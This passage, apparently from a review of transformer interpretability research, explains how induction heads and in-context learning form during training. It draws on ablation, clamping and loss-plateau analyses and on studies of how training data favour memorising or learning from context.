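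Timing alone is weak evidence of a cause. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and apart from a check on a second dataset, all the small models saw the same text in the same order. They had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one. They found no scheduled change in training settings that would explain the jump, but the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) later found, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, that batch size and context size predict when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. This fits the common window across model sizes.

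### Removing the heads and smearing the keys

For stronger evidence, Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations, each disabling one attention head in a snapshot of a small model. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. Disabling a head of another kind usually increased the in-context learning score, probably because the damaged model predicted less well by ordinary means, leaving more for in-context learning to contribute.

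These ablations kept all attention patterns from the intact model, so they do not measure what happens to an induction head when it loses its previous-token head. Results for models with feed-forward layers are harder to interpret, because in-context learning could depend on interactions between those layers and attention. Olsson and colleagues did not run the ablations on their large models, where the compute required rises faster than the number of parameters.

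They also changed the architecture so that one layer could form the circuit. In each head, a "smeared" key mixes the key of the current token with that of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns the number $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. When the fraction is near 0, B's key is almost entirely the key of the A before it, so a later A can match it directly. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later built on a related idea and proved that a single head in a single layer can represent an induction head if the architecture shifts both keys and values.

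Ablation shows only what a finished model depends on. Barez and colleagues point out that the smeared keys test whether the formation of the circuit causes the ability to develop. The experiment also weakens the rival explanation that the jump marks the moment when heads in different layers begin to work together in general, because a one-layer model made the jump once its keys contained the preceding token. This evidence covers only small models, since Olsson and colleagues report smeared keys for just one and two layers.

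They write that the case for induction heads "is stronger for small models than for large ones", and they grade their evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

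Larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms that combine heads could form in the same period of training and contribute more than induction heads do. The measure could also miss what large models do better. After the jump, loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, both in a two-layer model and in the one with 13 billion parameters. The large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the measure doesn't cover.

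### From single tokens to pairs

Text contains too many patterns for researchers to know the best prediction at each step. Edelman and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every training sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens and randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence.

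Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A A B A. A model that ignores it gives A and B equal probability. Counting single tokens favours A, which makes up five of the eight. Counting pairs favours B, because the four earlier As that have a successor were followed by B three times and by A once. For chains with uniformly random probabilities, the best estimate from pairs is

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

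where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of possible tokens.

| Method | Probability of A next | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single-token counts | 5/8 = 0.625 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Pair counts | (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.333 | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667 |

A two-layer induction circuit can compute the pair counts by attending equally to every token that followed an earlier A. This gives B a probability of 3/4 instead of the exact 2/3, but the difference shrinks as the sequence grows. Edelman and colleagues call a head that does this a statistical induction head.

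The two-layer, attention-only transformers first learned to predict from single-token counts, then from pair counts. Their loss fell quickly to the level achieved with single-token counts, stayed near it for a long time, and then dropped sharply to almost the best possible value. During this second drop, the model's probabilities moved away from the single-token predictions and towards the pair-count ones. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. The loss of a one-layer transformer never made the second drop.

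To study the order of learning, Edelman and colleagues reduced the circuit to a matrix $W$ and a list of numbers $v$. At position $p$, the score for token $i$ is

$$f_{p,i}=\sum_{t\le p}\Bigl(\sum_{l=0}^{t-1}v_l\,W_{x_p,\,x_{t-l}}\Bigr)\mathbf 1\{x_t=i\}.$$

The weights $v_l$ replace the first layer, where $v_l$ is the weight on looking back $l$ places. $W$ replaces the matching in the second layer, and the last factor is 1 if the token at position $t$ is $i$ and 0 otherwise. If only $v_1$ is non-zero and $W$ matches each token with itself, the scores are pair counts, which are 1 for A and 3 for B in the example. If only $v_0$ is non-zero and $W$ treats all tokens alike, the scores are single-token counts, which are 5 for A and 3 for B.

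When training on a two-token chain starts from uniform values, the first step of gradient descent already pushes $W$ towards matching each token with itself, but it pushes $v$ mostly towards $v_0$, the entry for the current position. $v_1$ becomes the largest entry only at the second step. The first layer gets a useful signal only once the second layer is partly right, and until then the model tends to predict from single-token counts.

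The calculation also predicts that, on the way to the solution, the weights for looking back three or five places grow too, although only looking back one place helps. Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in the full transformer shortly before its second drop. The reduced model reproduced the plateau less well, spending little or no time at the single-token solution.

The simpler solution may slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains that made single-token counts uninformative, the models learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This result is only suggestive, because these chains may also differ from the originals in how strongly each token depends on the one before.

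On sequences in which each token depends on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages in training. They first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then used the statistics of single tokens, then pairs, and finally triples. Models with one head per layer did not get beyond pairs. However, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can represent the solution for any number of previous tokens if it has feed-forward layers between its attention layers.

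### Several heads with additive effects

Trained networks often have several induction heads, although the textbook circuit has only one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with randomly assigned labels, then a third character from one of the same two classes, which the model had to label. They measured in-context learning as few-shot accuracy.

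The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads, and Head 3 was the strongest and formed first.

Head 3 achieved about 98 per cent accuracy with the other second-layer heads disabled. The other heads also achieved about 98 per cent without Head 3, and removing any one of them had almost no effect. The heads' contributions add together, and the remaining heads can make up for a missing one. Ablating one head at a time can therefore make a useful head look irrelevant, as Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge for their own ablations. The connections between layers were redundant too, with three previous-token heads supplying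 several induction heads.

The extra heads did speed up learning. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head to work throughout training, the network learned the task later, but it still learned it whichever head they chose. Barez and colleagues cite this study as a case where gradual changes in many heads combine to produce a sharp effect. Yet the networks with only one working second-layer head also showed a plateau and a sudden drop, so the combined effect of many heads cannot fully explain the sharp change.

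### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues looked for the cause of the sudden drop inside a single induction circuit. They used clamping, which fixes the output of one part of the computation at its correct form from the start of training while the rest learns normally. Unlike ablation, which tests what a trained model needs, clamping tests which part was delaying the others during training.

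To illustrate, suppose training adjusts three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, to bring their product to 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this quantity is about 0.01. If $a$ starts at 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, so $a$ changes about 90 times as fast, and the error shrinks exponentially without a plateau. Singh and colleagues used vectors in place of the three numbers and found the same contrast.

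They then clamped parts of the real circuit, with Head 3 as the only working head in the second layer:

| Part clamped | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
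| The first-layer operation and copying | close to exponential |
| The first-layer operation and matching | smooth and exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the sudden drop in loss: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and treated copying as easy. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the loss curve, which also shows the limits of tracking a single visible part.

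Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, also explained how the induction head emerges with a small number of interacting quantities. They proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space. They found that three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence, and that the time it takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. These three dimensions need not correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues identified.

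Singh and colleagues also used clamping to explain why different changes to the data delay the circuit. Adding more classes of character or more labels made the sudden drop come later. When they trained each part with the others clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not train a language model to test this.

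## Why the training loss stalls and then drops

Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments suggest that the loss plateaus when several parts of a network each learn slowly until the others are in place. Zucchet and colleagues simplified this to two parts, an attention pattern and a matrix of output weights, so that they could write down the equations of training and estimate how long the plateau lasts.

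### One relevant token among many

Each training example is a sequence of $T$ tokens, and each token $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The correct answer is $y^*=W^*x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix, so only the last token matters. The model computes

$$y=W\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i x_i,$$

where softmax turns the scores $a_i$ into the attention weights $\alpha_i$. Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and these scores. To solve the task, the model must put all its attention on the last token and make $W$ equal to $W^*$.

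Training starts with $W=0$ and equal scores, and follows gradient flow on the loss averaged over all possible data. Under these conditions, the irrelevant tokens always share one score and $W$ remains a multiple of $W^*$, so two numbers describe the whole model. The attention gap $\Delta a$ is the last token's score minus the score of the others. The alignment $w$ is the projection of $W$ onto $W^*$, which starts at 0 and reaches $\sqrt d$ when the two matrices are equal. The attention on the last token and the loss are then

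$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}},\qquad L=\frac12\left[\frac{(\sqrt d-\alpha w)^2}{d}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2w^2}{d(T-1)}\right].$$

The term with $\sqrt d-\alpha w$ is the error in what the model takes from the relevant token, and the other term is noise from the remaining tokens. Gradient flow on this loss gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{\alpha(\sqrt d-\alpha w)}{d}-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2w}{d(T-1)},$$

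$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt}=\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left[\sqrt d-\alpha w+\frac{(1-\alpha)w}{T-1}\right].$$

The useful signal for $w$ is proportional to the attention $\alpha$, and $w$ multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation for the attention gap. At the start $w=0$, so the attention doesn't change. The alignment grows, but only at a rate of $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, because the relevant token gets $1/T$ of the attention. As $w$ rises, the attention begins to shift towards the last token, which strengthens the signal for $w$ and so speeds up the shift. The loss barely moves during this time because it depends mainly on the product $\alpha w$, and both factors are still small.

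The equations also describe less idealised training. Zucchet and colleagues compared them with five runs that started from random weights and took ordinary gradient steps on batches of 32 examples. The loss, attention and alignment all closely followed the predicted curves.

### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, $\alpha\approx(1+\Delta a)/T$, and the noise terms are negligible if $d$ and $T$ are large. With $\lambda=1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, the equations become

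$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\lambda(1+\Delta a),\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\lambda w,$$

and their solution is $w=\sinh\lambda t$ and $\Delta a=\cosh\lambda t-1$. Substituting this into the loss gives $L\approx\tfrac12(1-\lambda\sinh 2\lambda t)$. The time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is therefore approximately

$$t_\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right),$$

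leaving out a factor of 2 inside the logarithm. For $d=64$, $T=512$ and a fall of 80 per cent, this is about 16,600 units of time, where one unit corresponds to 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If the relevant token occurs $B$ times in the sequence, $T/B$ replaces $T$. Eight occurrences reduce the estimate to about 1,500.

The formula predicts the plateau's scaling more accurately than its length. Zucchet and colleagues simulated the two equations and found a plateau length of $1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$, which is about 5,600 for the same example and 710 with eight occurrences. The linear approximation overestimates the plateau's length because it makes attention grow in proportion to $1+\Delta a$, while softmax makes it grow exponentially.

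Keeping the exponential gives a better estimate. While attention is small, $\alpha\approx e^{\Delta a}/T$, so $dw/dt\approx\lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $d\Delta a/dt\approx\lambda we^{\Delta a}$. Dividing one by the other gives $\Delta a=w^2/2$, and the time until $w$ runs away is

$$\frac1\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt d\,T\approx1.25\sqrt d\,T.$$

This is about 5,100 in the example. It contains no logarithm, which fits the simple power law in the simulations. The same approximation shows how little of the progress is visible in the loss:

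| Time | Alignment $w$ (target 8) | Attention on the last token | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 4,900 | 2 | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| 5,120 | 3 | 15% | 89% |

The loss falls by less than 1 per cent in the first 4,900 units of time and by another 10 percentage points in the next 220. The same two equations hold throughout, so no outside change causes the sudden drop.

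A different kind of repetition also shortens the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with the same vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The model quickly learns the right output for that vector, which raises the attention on the last token and so speeds up learning for all other vectors. In theory, this shortens the plateau by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$, or about 4 for $d=64$ and $p=0.5$. However, the repetition slows learning in the long run, and too much of it led to overfitting in full transformers.

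### The same task in a standard transformer

Zucchet and colleagues trained their two-layer, four-head transformer with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, and an extra entry in its vector marked it as relevant. The plateau followed a different power law, $0.76\,d^{1.29}T^{0.80}B^{-0.80}$. Eight occurrences of the relevant token shortened it by a factor of 5.3, compared with 7.8 in the simple model. To find out why the powers differ, they also trained a smaller transformer with and without Adam:

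| Model and optimiser | Power of $d$ | Power of $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two equations, gradient flow | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One layer and one head, ordinary gradient descent | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer and one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Two layers and four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |

Without Adam, the power of $T$ returns to about 1, so the optimiser probably accounts for much of that difference. Adam was also faster overall, by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task. The power of $d$ is harder to explain. It stayed above 1.2 in every reported variation, including one with the relevant token always in the same position. Something the simple model leaves out makes high-dimensional data much harder to learn. This may be because a real head has to learn key and query matrices, whereas the simple model adjusts its attention scores directly.

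### Output weights before attention

In the two equations, the output weights have to start changing before attention can. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves a similar result for a different task, in which the model must decide whether one particular symbol, out of $d$ possible ones, occurs in a word of any length. A single attention head takes a weighted average of the symbols in the word, and an output layer assigns a number to each symbol.

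Taking one gradient step on the attention weights and then fully training the output layer fails for at least one choice of symbol, however large the step is. Training works if it takes one step on the output layer, then one step on attention, and then trains the output layer until it converges. The order matters because the gradient for attention depends on the output layer. In the extreme case where the output layer assigns the same number to every symbol, the answer is the same wherever the head attends, so the gradient contains no information about where to attend.

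Training only one of the two layers also fails. The proof covers schedules that update one layer at a time, but people don't train transformers that way. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together, the output weights for the right symbol still separated from the others before the attention weights did.

### Three numbers that form an induction head

An induction head needs two attention patterns as well as output weights, so the model must learn more parts before the head works. Muşat and colleagues analysed this case with a prompt of $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items, whose label the model must give. Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each, merged query-key matrices and no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

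For vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 when $D=64$. The proof that only 19 numbers can change uses symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors together doesn't change the data distribution, so the average gradient must also stay the same under any such rotation. The only matrices with this property are multiples of the identity, so one number describes each block of weights that connects tokens. A similar argument leaves at most two numbers for each block that connects positions. The proof assumes that training starts from zero weights and uses the average gradient over all possible data. However, runs with ordinary gradient descent ended with the same structure.

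Three of the 19 numbers grew large during training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, and the third copies that label to the output. Their roles closely resemble those of the parts that Singh and colleagues clamped. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 numbers at zero, the induction head formed slightly faster.

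They then proved how long each of the three numbers takes to reach one half, assuming that the others are fixed at zero, that all input vectors are orthogonal and that the question always concerns the last pair. The three always emerge in the same order:

1. Copying takes a time proportional to $N$. Before the heads have learned anything, they return an average of the whole context, and the correct label makes up about $1/N$ of it.
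2. Matching takes a time proportional to $N^2$. It relies on the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer passes to its label, which weakens the signal by another factor of $N$.
3. Attention to the preceding item comes last and rises quickly, because the parts that use it are already in place.

The induction head as a whole therefore takes time proportional to $N^2$ to form, so doubling the number of pairs quadruples that time. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar relationship in ordinary transformers. On a similar recall task, the time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew with the 2.25th power of the number of pairs. They suspect the power is high because two attention patterns have to form together.

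The clamping experiments seem to conflict with the proof. Singh and colleagues shortened the plateau considerably by supplying the copying step, which is the quickest part to learn according to the proof. But their prompts contained only two pairs, and the difference between $N$ and $N^2$ matters only when $N$ is large.

### Which of three circuits wins

In a deeper model, several circuits can solve the same task. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to a broad class of tasks in which a model must relate tokens in its prompt. For a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, 28 numbers describe the query-key and output weights. Four of them matter in training. Three form an induction head, and the fourth is for associations stored in the weights.

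In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the starting values of two matching weights and recorded which circuit the trained model used. One of these weights belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2, and the other to the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

A large starting weight can help a circuit that does not use it. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins if its own weights start large, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large weight that it does not use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both weights to be large, including the one used by a competing circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 help each other, because both need the first layer to attend to the previous token. The circuit in layers 2 and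 3 competes with both for the use of shared layers. A large starting weight for it may therefore suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and indirectly favour the one in layers 1 and 2.

The boundaries between the winning regions were sharp wherever the circuit in layers 2 and 3 was involved, so a small difference in the starting weights can change which mechanism a model ends up with. This could make it harder to find one standard circuit in larger models, which have many more pairs of heads. Musat and colleagues proved that, if the value matrices are fixed, a model whose weights have the simple structure keeps it throughout training. They observed in their experiments that models with random starting weights move towards this structure, but did not prove it.

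### Several patterns and several drops

The two-equation model learns one attention pattern, and its loss drops once. If a task needs several patterns, the same process can repeat. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) trains a one-layer transformer with three heads on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. These twelve positions form three groups of four, and nearer groups influence the next token more.

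All three heads began with uniform attention. By step 60, all three attended mainly to the nearest group, even though one head would have been enough. By step 300, one head had moved to the middle group, and by step 1,000 each head covered a different group. To check that the predictions changed in the same stages, Yüksel and colleagues trained models that could see only the last four or the last eight tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of the four-token model, then to those of the eight-token model, and finally moved to the complete solution.

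Differences in importance separate the stages. When all three groups mattered equally, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. When the heads started with identical weights, they received identical gradients and learned only the most important pattern. In a simplified regression version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved that heads with nearly identical starting weights stay similar for a while, and that the more similar the starting weights are, the longer this is guaranteed to last. While one head diverges, the output weights of the others temporarily cancel the errors it introduces.

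Baherwani and colleagues found a similar staircase on a task with 16 output bits, each of which records whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads had long plateaus and sharp drops. At each drop, the model learned which three input bits determined one output bit. During one drop they examined closely, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct positions. The order and times at which the model learned the output bits varied between seeds. With thousands of output bits, the drops could blur into a smooth curve.

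### Hidden progress during a plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) examined the internals of small transformers while their loss was stalled. In their main task, the moving-window sum, the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must repeat the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For example, if the input begins 5, 14, 9, the correct output begins 5, 2, 6. The transformer has a single layer, made up of one attention head and a feed-forward network. It is trained on 256 new sequences at every step, so it cannot make progress by memorising examples.

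During the plateau, the model already copies the first number correctly, which is the easiest part of the task, but the rest of its output is mostly repetition. After about 50 steps, around 80 per cent of neighbouring output tokens are identical. The hidden states at different output positions also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity near 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Neither the repetition nor the similarity is present at the start of training, so gradient descent produces both.

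Gopalani and Hu also measured the share of attention that falls on the positions needed for each answer. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely fell, and both the repetition and the similarity of the hidden states decreased. The attention share is therefore a progress measure, a quantity that changes while the main score stays flat.

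Such a measure can't easily give advance warning, because computing it requires knowing which attention pattern the model will end up using, and researchers usually learn this from a finished model. Zucchet and colleagues make the same objection to progress measures in general.

Gopalani and Hu found the plateau in the main model, which uses linear attention without softmax, and got similar results with softmax. This rules out an explanation others had proposed for abrupt learning, that the plateau is caused by the very small gradients softmax can produce. Attention may not be essential either. Zucchet and colleagues point out that the loss also stalls and then drops in simple networks without attention when their output depends on a product of weights.

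To test whether slow attention learning causes the plateau, Gopalani and Hu intervened during training:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention at the correct positions by 10 from the start | faster learning; similarity of hidden states peaks briefly at about 0.6 |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | longer plateau, with more repetition and more similar hidden states |
| Fix the attention pattern in its final form | no significant plateau or repetition |
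| Fix the feed-forward layer or the embeddings in their final form | plateau and repetition remain |

In a related intervention on their 16-bit task, Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the correct attention scores, which made the model learn smoothly and almost at once.

The two-equation model reconciles these results with the finding that output weights learn first. With $d=64$ and $T=512$, if all attention is on the last token from the start, the alignment grows without a plateau and the loss falls to a fifth of its initial value in about 50 units of time. If instead the output weights are correct and fixed from the start, attention still has to grow from $1/512$, and the loss stalls for about 500 units. Starting with correct attention therefore saves more time than starting with correct output weights, even though the output weights begin to learn earlier.

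The interventions support a causal role for attention in these small models. They provide less evidence about the roles of repetition and parallel hidden states, because changing attention changed both of these along with the length of the plateau. The parallel states could prolong the plateau or merely accompany it. Repetition can also take forms other than long runs of one token. When Gopalani and Hu used a task whose correct answers never contain the same token twice in a row, the model did not produce such runs, but it still used only a few different tokens early in training.

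### Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same signs in language models. They used checkpoints of four Pythia models from 2023, with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and of OLMo-2 from 2024, with 7 billion parameters. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 multiple-choice science questions and compared the last-layer hidden states for those tokens.

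| Model | Checkpoint | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four sizes | before training | 0.4 to 0.65 |
| Pythia, four sizes | after a few steps | above 0.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | step 150, the earliest available | about 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 7B | step 600 | about 0.43 |

For many questions, the early Pythia models repeated one token, such as a line break. This repetition alone could make the hidden states similar, but the similarity was just as high when the models sampled tokens from their predicted probabilities. The OLMo-2 checkpoints show only the fall in similarity, because none exist from before step 150.

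The checks show that language models of up to 7 billion parameters briefly go through a state like the one in the small transformers. Gopalani and Hu did not compare the similarity with the loss at those checkpoints, so it is not established that these models were on a plateau. They also did not measure attention progress in the language models, where no single correct pattern exists, or intervene on their attention. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had so far learned only how common each token is. They would then make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so their hidden states could be almost parallel without any stalled ability.

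In language models, the evidence that attention holds back abilities comes from Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, which copied later attention patterns into earlier checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The experiment compares neighbouring checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the new patterns had been forming gradually during the preceding plateau.

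## How training data decides between memorising and learning from context

Most of the tasks so far had one solution, but ordinary text often allows two. A language model can complete "Barack" with "Obama" by using an association stored in its weights or by using an earlier occurrence of the full name in the prompt. The training data largely determine which strategy a small transformer learns, and a model that first learns to use the prompt can later stop doing so.

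### One task with two solutions

Researchers compare the strategies on a task like the one Singh and colleagues used to study induction heads, in which a model sees pictures of handwritten characters with number labels and must label one more picture. The difference is that each character now keeps the same label throughout training. Suppose character X has the label 24 and character Y has 25. After the sequence X, 24, Y, 25, X, a model can reach the right answer, 24, in two ways. It can recall X's label, which is in-weights learning, or find the earlier X and copy the number after it, which is in-context learning. Both work on the training data, so researchers use different prompts to tell them apart:

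| Test prompt | Answer from the weights | Answer from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| X, with no other X in the prompt | 24 | none |
| X, after examples that label X as 25 and Y as 24 | 24 | 25 |
| A new character, after an example that labels it 0 | none | 0 |

In these experiments, in-context learning means few-shot accuracy on such prompts, not the fall in loss along the context.

### Bursts, rare classes and skewed frequencies

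Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on this task in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their pictures came from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every sequence had eight labelled pictures before the final one. In a "bursty" sequence, three of the eight showed the same character as the final picture, and three showed another character so that the model could not just repeat the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the labelled pictures rarely helped. Text is similarly bursty, since a name that is rare overall may occur many times in one article.

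The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the model learned from context and the less it stored in its weights. Burstiness alone was not enough. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600, and again with 12,800, which included rotated and mirrored copies, while in-weights learning declined. One reason for the decline is that each character became rarer, but the model with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each.

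Giving each character several possible labels also favoured learning from context, as did using more varied drawings of each character. More varied drawings make the task harder for both strategies, but Chan and colleagues conclude that the variation hampers memorising more than copying from context.

None of these models could both memorise and learn from context, as large language models can. Models gained both abilities when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the $k$-th most common character proportional to $1/k^\alpha$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. With $\alpha=0$, all 12,800 characters were equally common and the model learned only from context. With $\alpha=1$, the ten most common characters made up about 29 per cent of the data. The model memorised those ten and could still learn new characters from the prompt. With $\alpha=3$,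 the three most common made up 97 per cent, and the model did not learn from context. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law with an exponent near 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up.

The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and keep a running summary, never beat chance on the in-context test, even with the same number of parameters and the same data as the transformers. All these experiments used images. They are relevant to language because text has similar statistics, but Chan and colleagues left training on next-token prediction to future work.

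### A drop from three nested functions

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers of one head each and a three-layer classifier on top. He replaced the pictures with random vectors. Each class $k$ has a fixed centre $\mu_k$ with 63 entries, and each item is

$$x=\frac{\mu_k+\varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}},$$

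where $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\varepsilon$ sets the variation within a class. A prompt has eight item-label pairs, and there are 32 possible labels. More classes, more variation and more copies of the relevant class in the prompt all favoured in-context learning. A Zipf exponent of 1 again produced both abilities.

Reddy suggests that whichever strategy first brings the loss close to zero leaves almost no gradient for learning the other. More classes and more variation slow memorising, while more copies in the prompt speed up learning from context, as repetition shortened the plateau for Zucchet and colleagues. With an exponent of 1, the network soon memorises the common classes, but the many rare ones still contribute enough loss for an induction head to form. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) also attributes the switch between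 strategies to their different learning speeds.

Accuracy on new classes rose in the same two stages that Singh and colleagues observed. It rose slowly from 1/32 towards 1/8 as the network learned to pick a label from the prompt at random, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent when an induction head formed. To explain the jump, Reddy replaced the attention layers with two adjustable numbers, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching. Together with the classifier, these two numbers reproduced the jump and all the effects of the training data.

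He then reduced the classifier to one number as well. Let $p$ be the strength of attention to the previous token, $m$ the strength of matching and $c$ the strength with which the classifier turns a label it receives into the same label as output. For $N$ pairs and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\ln\!\left[1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right],$$

$$z=\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,c,\qquad y=\frac{e^p}{e^p+N}\,m.$$

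Here $y$ is the attention score of the correct label, $z$ is its lead over the other labels in the prompt, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in the prompt. The function of $p$ sits inside the function of $m$, which in turn multiplies $c$. Some illustrative values for $N=8$ and $L=32$ show the consequence:

| $p$ (previous token) | $m$ (matching) | $c$ (classifier) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
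| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Attention to the previous token is useless without matching, and both are useless without the classifier. If all three numbers start at zero, only $c$ has a gradient, of size $(L-N)/\bigl(L(2N+1)\bigr)$, or 0.044 in this example. $c$ grows slowly while the network learns to name labels from the prompt. As $c$ grows, $m$ gets a gradient, and as $m$ grows, $p$ gets one too, so the loss falls slowly at first and then sharply.

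The formula also predicts that the jump will fail when $L=N$. Every prompt then contains every label, so naming a label from the prompt is no better than guessing and the gradient for $c$ vanishes. When Reddy trained the network with the simplified attention on eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six seeds found the in-context solution. The full two-layer network also learned it reliably only when there were more labels than pairs. A simple early strategy therefore helps here, whereas in the Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues it seemed to slow learning. The difference may be that naming labels trains classifier weights that the induction head also needs.

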